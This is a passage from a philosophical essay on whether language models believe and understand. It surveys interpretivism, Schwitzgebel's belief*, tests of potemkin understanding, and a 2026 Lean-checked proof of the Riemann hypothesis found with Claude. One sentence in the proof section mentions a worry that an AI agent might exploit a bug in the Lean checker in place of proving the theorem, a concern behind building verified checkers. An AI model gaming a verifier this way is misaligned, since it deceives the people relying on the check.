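In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) defends that stronger claim with an argument about color. Every surface reflects a certain percentage of the light at each wavelength, and many physicalists identify its color with this reflectance profile. Curry objects that surfaces with different profiles can look exactly the same color to one person in one setting, and that a single thing can look different to different perceivers. In the 2010s, a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet because about 60% of people saw the stripes as white and gold and about 30% saw them as blue and black. Crocuses that look purple to us probably look yellowish to bees.

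Psychologists call such a two-way separation a double dissociation. Curry infers that perceived colors are relations between surfaces and perceivers, much as being nutritious is a relation between food and an organism. Wood is nutritious for termites but not for people, and nobody asks whether it is nutritious in itself. Physicists can still call the reflectance profile a color, provided they don't confuse it with the color people see.

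He finds the same pattern in belief. Delia orders a coffee and warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is very hot. Mo, the barista, pours it. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. But Mo's mind represents a French roast from Guatemala at 196°F, while Roger calls any drinking vessel a mug and doesn't know that there are kinds of coffee. Their dispositions also differ, since only Roger is likely to conclude that every cup in the café is full of very hot coffee. People can therefore share an everyday belief while having quite different internal states and dispositions.

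Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, describes a Catholic parishioner who attends mass every Sunday and professes her faith, but says in Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her deacon takes her at her word and thinks she disbelieves in the resurrection. Her priest thinks she believes in it and has some questions. The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Curry holds that she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest and disbelieves in it relative to the deacon, just as the dress in the viral photograph is white and gold for some people and blue and black for others.

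He concludes that we should distinguish two things called belief. Attitudes of belief are what people attribute to each other in everyday life. They are patterns in how someone acts, thinks and feels that an attributor recognizes as taking the world to be a certain way, and they exist only in relation to attributors. Cognitive states of belief are the inner states that some cognitive scientists posit to explain how a mind works. If brains turned out to contain no such states, people would still have attitudes of belief.

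The coffee example shows only that everyday belief is a coarser category than any particular inner state, which a functionalist can accept by describing the state's role more abstractly. Curry replies that something has to determine which dispositions belong to the role. Delia's tendency to blow on her coffee is part of believing that it is hot, but her tendency to sneeze when there are daisies beside it is not, and he thinks our practice of attributing beliefs determines this. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit agree that everyday practice determines which states we call beliefs, but hold that the states exist independently of the practice. Their position resembles the reference-fixing model, and the coffee example doesn't rule it out.

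The argument therefore depends mostly on the example of the parishioner, which can be interpreted in other ways. Perhaps "believes in the resurrection" is vague and she is a borderline case, or the priest and the deacon use "believe" in slightly different senses. Curry allows that other philosophers will describe such cases differently, but insists that nothing in the person's own makeup makes one attribution correct. He also says that the comparison with color only illustrates the argument, so readers could reject his view of color and still accept his view of belief. He makes a good case against identifying everyday beliefs with particular inner states. His case that beliefs depend on the people who attribute them is weaker, because a vague category can have borderline members without depending on anyone's judgment.

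### Ideal and actual interpreters

Davidson and Dennett would each try to settle the disagreement over the parishioner with a norm of interpretation. Davidson holds that the right interpretation makes her most intelligible as a rational agent. The priest and the deacon share a world and can compare what they know, so if they still disagree, at least one of them lacks evidence or is being irrational. Dennett thinks the better interpretation is the one that predicts more of her behavior. If two interpretations predict equally well over the long run, there is no fact about which is correct, though he expects such ties to be rare.

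Curry rejects both norms. He cites evidence that people attribute beliefs differently across cultures, and that they do so to explain, regulate and evaluate each other as well as to predict. He sees no reason to think that one of these purposes determines what someone believes. He replaces the ideal interpreter with actual people, each of whom has a personal and perhaps rather messy model of belief. This makes belief more like taste than like red on Wright's account, which ties the color to normal eyesight.

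Bruno Mölder also starts from ordinary practice but keeps a common standard. As Curry describes his view, what someone believes depends on a canonical ascription, which is partly determined by how ordinary people interpret each other. Mölder regards attributing beliefs correctly as an essentially social and normative ability. An ideal interpreter would therefore add little, because she would either follow the shared practice, which already supplies the standard, or depart from it and no longer be judging what we call belief.

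Curry's view may not allow Dawkins and Marcus to both be right about Claude. The priest and the deacon agree about all the parishioner's dispositions, but nobody has established comparable agreement about Claude's. As long as people disagree about how a model will respond to unfamiliar questions, at least part of their disagreement is about its behavior, and Curry's relativism doesn't apply to that part.

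### Making a belief or reading it

Interpretivists also differ over whether interpretation helps to make something a belief or only detects a pattern that is there anyway. In later work, Dennett described beliefs as "real patterns". As Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, his criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if and only if one can describe the data more efficiently than by listing every element. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and a small cluster called a glider travels across the grid. Someone who tracks the glider can predict what will happen without calculating every cell. On this version of interpretivism, beliefs, like the glider, exist whether or not anyone notices them.

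Byrne separates the two positions by asking whether the theory needs an interpreter. Suppose someone claimed that believing snow is white just is being disposed to produce the words "snow is white". One could add an interpreter who knows about the disposition and announces the belief, but she would add nothing to the theory, and Byrne wouldn't count it as interpretivism. For the same reason, he doesn't count the philosopher David Lewis as an interpretivist. Lewis wrote about interpreting a man named Karl, but he wanted to know how the other facts about Karl determine what Karl believes, whether or not anyone could discover it.

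By this test, the real-patterns view is a borderline case. Efficient description can be defined mathematically, without mentioning an interpreter. But someone has to decide which behavior to predict and how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description, and those decisions depend on the interests of whoever is predicting. Byrne thinks Dennett never tried to eliminate the interpreter. Without an interpreter, the view becomes hard to distinguish from a dispositional account such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, and Socrates would not object to it. Only a view like Curry's, on which a pattern becomes a belief through its relation to an attributor, makes belief like color in the relevant way.

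### What interpretivism implies about language models

Keeling and Street think that someone interpreting a language model should interpret the character in the conversation, such as the helpful assistant that answers a user's questions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting presence of such a character an illusion, because different copies of a model, perhaps in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, may process successive steps of one conversation. Keeling and Street reply that the character arises in the exchange between user and model, not inside any one copy, and that its earlier states influence its later ones through the record of the conversation.

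Interpretivists don't think every interpretable character has a mind. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in Dungeons & Dragons, her friend Callum can predict the Queen's next move from the Queen's desires. He can do at least as well by considering Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about how the Queen behaves. This also helps when Roberta breaks character. Since the players' minds explain everything the characters' minds would, an interpretivist has no reason to conclude that the characters have minds too.

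In the same way, a chatbot's character would no longer count as having a mind if the model underneath were an actor with a mind of its own. Keeling and Street argue that the model is not such an actor, citing early evidence that, outside assistant conversations, models trained as assistants behave much like models trained only to predict text. They conclude that, given interpretivism, the characters plausibly have beliefs, desires and intentions, but they don't try to show that interpretivism is true.

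This account handles GPT-4.5's persona better than the transparency model does. An interpretivist can say that the instruction to be introverted and use slang produced a different character with different apparent beliefs about itself, without having to say that it made the system intelligent. Both characters can be interpreted as understanding the interrogator's English.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a puzzle about names. A language model can make up a new name for a new thing, and the name seems to refer to that thing even though no author ever used it that way. This is hard to explain if the model is, as some people think, a kind of library, which passes on what human authors meant without meaning anything itself. One explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to the thing. Interpretationists,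 as Lederman and Mahowald call them, can accept this explanation because attributing beliefs and intentions to the model explains its behavior more simply than the details of its implementation do.

Their argument also gives some evidence to people who are unsure about interpretationism. Suppose someone is 30% confident that it is true. She thinks that if it is true, the new names should raise her confidence from 50% to 90% that models have beliefs. Her overall confidence that they do should then rise by 12 percentage points, provided the evidence doesn't affect her other opinions. The increase shrinks as her confidence in interpretationism falls, so the argument won't persuade someone who is certain that belief requires more than interpretable behavior.

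In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids relying on interpretivism by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behavior is interpretable as believing that p, and he defines quasi-desires similarly. Interpretivists define belief and desire this way, but Chalmers uses these definitions only for the new terms and says they leave open whether language models have beliefs. A programmer can say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without taking a position on whether it believes anything.

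In 2023, Bram van Dijk and colleagues made a pragmatist proposal that also emphasizes prediction. They argue that we attribute understanding and intentions to other people because doing so lets us predict their behavior while ignoring the complicated processes underneath. It could make sense to attribute them to language models for the same reason. This would justify talking about a model's understanding when such talk is useful. Whether the talk is also true depends on whether one accepts Dennett's further claim that being predictable in this way is all there is to having these states.

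### Does the view attribute too much?

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretivism attributes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Simple machines illustrate the problem. Chalmers, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and says that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it carries a map. We can interpret it as believing that the apartment has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor. Congdon adds that the chatbot ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it talks to. The difference between ELIZA and a modern language model doesn't feel to him like a matter of degree.

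Chalmers can accept all this, because he never said that quasi-beliefs were beliefs. An interpretivist about belief itself needs another reply, and Keeling and Street offer one based on the film *Cast Away*. Chuck, stranded on an island, befriends a volleyball with a painted face and calls it Wilson. He attributes a rich mental life to Wilson, but this doesn't help him predict what the ball will do, since it moves only when something pushes it. If Chuck's brother arrived and each of them predicted Wilson's behavior from its supposed thoughts, we would have no reason to expect their predictions to agree. Different users of a chatbot, by contrast, can all test their guesses about its character against what it says next and correct them.

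ELIZA also replies to users, so they can test their guesses about it. One could deny that it has beliefs because its short list of rules, which match keywords and rearrange the user's own words, predicts its replies better than any supposed desire does. But then a system's beliefs would depend on what else we know about it. If researchers someday found a short and accurate description of how a language model works, the model would lose its beliefs even though it had not changed.

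A better reason to exclude ELIZA is that the interpretation fails over a longer conversation. Someone who really wanted to know about you would use your answers, notice when you contradicted yourself, and understand a question you had rephrased. ELIZA does almost none of this, and a user who expects it to will soon be disappointed. Current language models do much of it. An interpretivist who requires attributions to hold up across varied circumstances can therefore exclude ELIZA while counting at least some models. She will probably have to grant the Roomba some beliefs about the apartment, which is less strange if having a belief doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence.

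The same requirement can count against language models. Congdon points out that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's apparent values, and thinks that quasi-beliefs so easily displaced are of limited use. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also treat stability as the crucial question. They found that the models' behavior in games suggested the sort of planning that beliefs and desires would explain, but they didn't consider the evidence decisive. Chalmers replies that a consistent core is enough for interpretation, even if a model is too inconsistent on some subjects to have any quasi-beliefs about them. This seems right about many factual matters, since a model playing a villain will usually still treat Paris as the capital of France. It is less convincing about a model's values, which the instruction changes. Keeling and Street could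 say that the villain is another character with its own values, but then the values belong to the character and tell us little about how the model will behave in its next conversation.

The over-attribution objection is weaker than it first appears, at least against versions of interpretivism that require stable and testable patterns. A critic might still insist that a system can meet this requirement without having beliefs. This raises the question of how an interpretivist can explain mistakes that every good interpreter would make.

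### From belief to understanding, reasoning and empathy

Interpretivists have mostly written about belief and desire, but their arguments apply better to understanding than to reasoning or empathy. Davidson's interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. Similarly, anyone who interprets a model as believing that Paris is the capital of France, based on its sentences, must also interpret it as understanding the word "capital". If interpretability determines whether a model has the belief, it also determines whether the model has a modest kind of linguistic understanding.

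Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that a simple text-only chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. He finds it natural to speak loosely of such a system's beliefs but urges caution, though he thinks less caution is needed as systems gain cameras and the ability to act. An interpreter judging how far a system's understanding extends could take these abilities into account, because someone who understands "the pot is full" can normally do more than talk about it.

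It is harder for an interpreter to judge whether a system understands a subject than whether it understands a sentence. An interpreter could take both LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls, to believe that it falls a certain distance in two seconds. To distinguish them by their behavior, the interpreter has to try cases that aren't in LOOK-UP's table. If understanding is the ability to handle such cases, a sufficiently thorough interpreter can determine whether a system has it. If understanding also requires a representation of how distance depends on time, the interpreter has to look inside the system.

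Reasoning fits interpretivism less well because it is a process. An interpreter makes sense of an answer by finding beliefs that would support it, but the system may not have reached the answer from those beliefs. If a model says that 17 times 24 is 408, an interpreter can take it to have multiplied the numbers, though it may have memorized the result. Curry denies that everyday beliefs are the inner causes of behavior and leaves those causes, which would include the process of reasoning, to cognitive science. So interpreting a model can show that its conclusion is reasonable given its beliefs, but not that it reached the conclusion by reasoning.

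If empathy only requires recognizing someone's grief and responding to it suitably, interpretation could settle whether a model has it. We may be able to interpret a chatbot as believing that a user is grieving and wanting to comfort her. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributions of this kind, arguing that everyday practice gives us a reason to credit language models with undemanding states such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, though further evidence could defeat that reason. It recommends more caution about consciousness, and Keeling and Street take no position on whether their characters are conscious. If empathy also requires feeling some of the grief, the question would remain open even if the model's replies perfectly fit the user's needs.

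## Understanding as what a system can do

Interpretivists study a system's behavior because an interpreter must base an interpretation on it. Functionalists about understanding think that having the right pattern of abilities is enough for understanding, with or without an interpreter. Suppose a system can explain why bread rises, predict what happens without yeast, and work out what went wrong with a flat loaf unlike any it has come across. On this view, it understands something about baking, and would understand just as much if nobody ever asked it a question.

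Philosophers disagree about which abilities matter most. Chen and colleagues list several candidates, including recognizing instances of a thing, solving problems and weighing competing explanations. They also report James Woodward's proposal that grasping how things are connected means being able to answer "What if things had been different?" This proposal helps explain why reciting facts is not enough. Someone can memorize the sentence "yeast makes bread rise", but not the answers to every question about what would happen with, say, twice the yeast, a colder kitchen or no sugar.

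Drawing inferences is another such ability. Inferring that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle requires knowing that cars are vehicles. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes inferential semantics, the part of meaning that relates pieces of text to each other, from referential semantics, the part that relates words to the world. He thinks it would be odd to deny that language models have inferential semantics, because they are too small to have memorized all the inferences they get right. Søgaard takes this to mean that they have some internal model of the world, but a functionalist who cares only about abilities doesn't need to draw that conclusion.

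Functionalists can treat understanding as a general ability and a test score as only evidence of it. Someone who gives a model 300 logic problems and concludes that it can reason means more than that it can solve those 300. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat performance as evidence of a more general ability, and include unfamiliar cases to find out how far that ability extends.

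### A machine that nobody meets

Suppose a space probe is still travelling long after its builders have died. It enters a dust cloud thicker than any they planned for, works out that the dust is slowing it down, tries its shield at two angles and keeps the one at which it loses less speed. On a functionalist account, the probe understands something about dust and drag because it can do these things, even though nobody will ever find it.

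A defender of response-dependence can agree that the probe understands, because her account concerns what suitable observers *would* judge, and an engineer watching the probe might well judge that it understands. The two accounts could agree about every existing system and still disagree about why. The functionalist thinks the engineer would be right because of what the probe can do, while the defender of response-dependence thinks those abilities matter only because they would lead the engineer to that judgment. If suitable observers turned out to respond only to fluent speech, she would have to say that a probe that cannot talk understands nothing, even if it steers well.

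The accounts can also lead to different verdicts. Suppose the builders, fearing thieves, made the probe erase its memory whenever anyone approaches or signals it. An observer who came to judge it would find a blank machine, so by the simple schema the probe understands nothing, even while its memory is intact. Wright's repaired version, which he designed for the chameleon in the dark, leaves the question open while nobody is there. The functionalist can still say that the probe understands dust, because it is still disposed to turn its shield if the dust thickens. It is no longer disposed to answer questions, since any question would wipe its memory.

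Curry objects that our practice of judging each other determines which dispositions count. Functionalists can reply, much as Jackson and Pettit do for belief, that whether a system has those dispositions still doesn't depend on who is judging. Similarly, when astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped counting as one. Their vote decided which features matter, but not whether Pluto has them.

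### Superficialism about belief

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view of this kind about belief in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He argues that what someone believes depends entirely on "superficial" facts, which are fairly easy to observe, and not on deep facts about neurons or low-level architecture. These superficial facts must constitute the belief, not just always vary with it. Observers therefore have no special role, even though they can usually find out these facts.

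Schwitzgebel's surface includes three kinds of disposition: behavioral dispositions, phenomenal dispositions (tendencies to have certain conscious experiences) and cognitive dispositions (tendencies to enter other mental states). Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous has behavioral dispositions to say so if asked and to refuse to wear them. She also tends to feel revolted when she sees a pair, which is a phenomenal disposition, and to think less of the taste of a friend who buys some, which is a cognitive one. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, since she might keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. For Schwitzgebel, having the belief is just having this whole pattern robustly, across many situations. He compares it to being an extravert, which is a matter of how one tends to act, think and feel, whatever sort of brain produces those tendencies.

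The cognitive dispositions may seem to bring inner states back in. Schwitzgebel replies that one can define those states by the further behavior and experience they lead to, so that in principle they are only placeholders in one large network. Functionalists who care about internal roles, by contrast, look for a state inside the system that, for example, the sight of rain produces and that combines with a wish to stay dry to make someone pick up an umbrella. Schwitzgebel doesn't need a separable state with that role. On his view, if a person reliably takes the umbrella, expects wet streets and isn't surprised by the puddles, she believes that it is raining.

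Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, extends a similar idea to consciousness. He argues that a machine could have a conscious, intelligent mind if its inputs and outputs were related as a human brain's are, whatever its internal structure. Functionalists who define mental states by their internal roles would disagree, particularly about machines like Block's conversational database.

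Schwitzgebel's best argument for ignoring deep structure concerns two friends, Trina and Jordan, who share all the dispositions that go with finding plaid dungarees hideous. Jordan's inner architecture is very unlike Trina's, so someone proposes that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would then want a third word for what they have in common, and we would use it in nearly every case, including for new acquaintances whose inner architecture we know nothing about. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is that word, because we attribute beliefs to predict what people will do, feel and infer.

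The argument is less convincing for reasoning. We care whether an accountant added up the figures or guessed, even when the total is correct. A superficialist can answer that we care because the guesser will get next month's total wrong, which is again a fact about dispositions. That explains much of our interest in how people reach their conclusions, though perhaps not all of it.

Other philosophers reject the view even for belief. Schwitzgebel reports that Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum consider it unscientific to define belief without looking at its underlying architecture. He replies that we can learn about human belief by studying human architecture, but not whether an alien or a computer believes anything. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, dispute his separate claim that dispositions handle "in-between" cases better than stored representations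 do. Curry's parishioner, who professes her faith but is unsure about Easter, looks like such a case. If she matches only part of the pattern for believing in the resurrection, as Schwitzgebel's view allows, her belief need not be relative to the priest or the deacon.

### Belief with an asterisk

Because Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the pattern, a machine that has none could at best be an in-between believer. He also expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any machine is conscious. To avoid waiting for them to agree, he defines *belief\**, which leaves out experience and requires only the behavioral dispositions and the cognitive ones that can be described in terms of behavior.

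By Schwitzgebel's definition, a language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often mentions it when it is relevant to another question, and rarely denies it or claims not to know. The model must also usually draw the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing, and all of this has to stay fairly stable unless new evidence comes in. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs serve much the same purpose, but he defines them by how one could interpret a system, whereas Schwitzgebel lists what the system would do.

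In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that it had no stable belief\* about this, and that models of the time mostly fell short of belief\*, although they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the example still shows why one has to ask about belief\* one subject at a time. Schwitzgebel recommends attributing belief\* whenever the pattern is good enough for the purpose.

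He predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk. If someone moves pills and a nursing robot looks for them in the drawer where they were yesterday, it is natural to say that the robot thinks they are still there. He expects that after enough such cases, asking whether the robot "really" believes it will seem like a philosopher's quibble.

One could define *understanding\** in the same way. How much this definition would leave out depends on the subject. Chen and colleagues mention that someone may know the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still understand this better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. If the improvement lies in the experience of seeing or imagining the ball and peppercorn, a system without experience could not gain it, though the system could do any calculation about the sizes. It is harder to think of anything similar that such a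 system would miss about long division.

### From answering questions to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT and similar models have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from things that almost everyone says about ChatGPT, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions. They then connect these actions to mental capacities. Answering a question normally takes knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and action involves intention. Anyone who accepts the everyday descriptions and these connections will end up attributing a whole mind to ChatGPT and treating it as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026).

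Cappelen and Dever think it is a fallacy to dismiss behavioral evidence of understanding because a model is "just" a next-token predictor. They reply to the objection that models lack something essential, such as a body, by arguing that either models have it or it isn't necessary. They often support the second answer by pointing to the variety of human capacities. They set consciousness aside and call their approach "evidential, not functionalist", because they argue that models have states such as understanding without claiming that those states consist in abilities. A functionalist can still use the argument, and so could someone who thinks that understanding depends on internal structure but that behavior is good evidence of it.

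The argument is weakest where it relies on the everyday description of ChatGPT as answering questions. A talking bathroom scale answers the question of how much someone weighs, and nobody concludes that it has beliefs about that person's weight. Cappelen and Dever could say that the scale doesn't answer in the full sense. But then a skeptic can ask whether ChatGPT does, and the two sides no longer agree that it answers questions.

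With people, we can safely infer one capacity from another because they nearly always occur together. Someone who can tell us when high tide is can usually also decide when to move her towel. We have to find out whether these capacities also occur together in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein took this more cautious approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examining internal representations and dispositions to act separately. Their caution seems justified, because at least one of the connections between capacities has failed to hold in experiments.

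### Defining a haiku and writing one

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will normally assume that the student can recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why this assumption works for people but may not for models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake when writing haikus. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have.

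They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as correct (1) or incorrect (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* that a person can get entirely right only if her interpretation is *f\**. A model has "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the same name, if

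> f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*.

In other words, the model passes the questions that would prove understanding in a person and still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

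The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples in the classification tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues report that rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the writing tasks, and Qwen2-VL failed 62%. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

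Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, asked them whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini in fewer than 2%. This inconsistency makes it harder to attribute a stable but mistaken idea of slant rhyme to GPT-4o, since the model doesn't seem to have any single idea of it.

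For a functionalist, these failures count directly against attributing understanding, because using a concept is part of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding purely by which texts a system accepts, so they found a gap between one ability and others. The failures don't suggest that the models had all the right abilities but lacked something else.

How surprising the gap is depends partly on how people would have done on the same tasks. The researchers didn't test a human comparison group, and relied on examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. But students can memorize definitions they can't apply, and the researchers concede that we might not trust someone's grasp of the quadratic formula until we had seen her use it a few times. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the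 concept, its later answers improved only modestly. Some of the errors may have had little to do with concepts, because models process text as tokens, not sounds, which makes rhymes and syllables hard for them. A single mistake is enough for potemkin understanding under the strict definition, so the error rates are more informative than the label.

The newest models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so its rates may not apply to the models of late 2026. In the study, training a model to reason at length did not automatically close the gap. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not, failed 36%. But R1 contradicted itself less often than V3. The researchers published their data, so others can repeat the test with current models.

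A more famous dispute from 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. That June, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could solve small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between pegs, but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move and didn't have room to do so for the larger puzzles. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen disks take at least 32,767. The critics also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. But the Apple researchers had also found that telling the models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, which these replies didn't address. That suggests the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure without making a mistake. This is a limit on what they could do, but a person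 who loses her place after several hundred moves may still understand the puzzle.

### A proof that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

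The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later and explained how people checked it. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent programs confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes creating one of them after people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen any agent try this without being asked.

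This evidence is very different from the evidence from Turing's game, because a slangy persona can win over interrogators but could not have made a proof checker accept an invalid step. People still had to judge whether the formal statement matches what Riemann meant. But that statement is short and was already in the library, and judging it doesn't require an opinion on whether Claude understands mathematics.

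On a functionalist view, the proof is strong evidence of reasoning. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so there was no proof to memorize. A program could in principle find a proof by trying every possible string of symbols until Lean accepted one, and the checkers would accept it too, because they examine only the proof and not how it was found. But like the chess program that Newman described, such a search would take far too long to be useful. To complete a 17-million-line proof, something had to keep choosing steps that were likely to advance it.

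It is less clear which system did the reasoning. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from a model with tools, and both from a larger system that includes a person. Alpöge guided the work for weeks and steered Claude towards the right approach, although by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is therefore mainly evidence of what Claude, Lean and Alpöge can do together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that contrasts the proof with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which its model produced from a single prompt. Those results are individually less famous but better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance.

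Whether anyone understands the Riemann proof is a separate question. Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released only the code. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao listed three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last.

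De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had already raised the problem in *After Math* in September, when OpenAI's AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. Until recently the two went together, because nobody could produce an enormously long logical proof without first having some of the ideas. They think a solution needs a proof that is both logical and intelligible, so they call OpenAI's result an answer but not yet a solution.

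Their complaint is about what human mathematicians understand. Claude could understand a proof that no person has understood, just as a specialist can understand one that baffles everyone else. By Woodward's standard, it should then be able to say what would go wrong with a weaker assumption and which parts of the argument would carry over to a related problem. The work also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis, which is some sign of the second ability. But Lean doesn't test for either ability, so a system could pass every check and still answer such questions badly.

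The Navier–Stokes result gives a reason to test this separately. OpenAI published a written proof alongside the Lean version, and Torres reports that the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof is still valid. The mismatch may have arisen when an AI translated one version into the other, so it doesn't show that the model misunderstood its own argument. But it does mean the written version can't serve as the model's explanation of what it proved in Lean. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, since they explained concepts correctly but then misused them.

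Mathematics also suits language models unusually well. A computer can check the results, and most of the work is relating statements to each other, which is the part of meaning Søgaard thinks models certainly have. A functionalist should therefore credit the systems behind these proofs with impressive mathematical reasoning, and probably with a good deal of mathematical understanding, but she has no reason yet to conclude that they understand a patient or a poem equally well.

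It is also hard to tell how far any success extends. Chen and colleagues consider this a major challenge for ability-based accounts, because an ability covers indefinitely many cases and nobody can test them all. Test results can also understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do badly under one set of conditions and well under another, and training it to do well on a particular test makes its score on that test weaker evidence of anything else. So even someone who thinks understanding consists entirely in abilities has a practical reason to look inside a model, because knowing how it produced its past answers may help her predict the ones she has no time to check.

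## Understanding as a matter of internal structure

On a mechanistic account, a model's internal workings determine whether it understands, as well as helping people predict its answers. Addition on a clock face shows how much this view can differ from one that counts only abilities. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. A clock with 113 hours works the same way, so 55 + 71 is 13. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, so someone could write all the answers in a table. A program that reads its answers from this table would agree on every sum with a program that adds the numbers and subtracts 113 when the total is too large.

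LOOK-UP, the imaginary program that predicts falls from a table of observations, fails when someone asks about a time that isn't in its table. The clock arithmetic table contains all 12,769 sums, so no unfamiliar sum could expose a program that uses it. If understanding this arithmetic consists in getting the sums right, that program understands it as well as one that represents how the answer depends on the numbers. Someone with a mechanistic account can say that only the second program understands it, because the first stores the sums as unconnected facts.

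A functionalist may reply that understanding includes other abilities, such as explaining the sums. But neither program can explain anything, and the two still seem to differ.

### Concepts and facts

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz develop this thought into a theory of machine understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish conceptual, state-of-the-world and principled understanding by what a model connects, and for each kind they look for an internal structure that makes the connections. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a network's internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs.

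Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge may appear in a model's input as "the colored bridge in SF", under its name in another language, or in a photograph. Having one internal state that responds to the bridge in all these forms helps the model predict text well. Interpretability researchers call such a state a feature.

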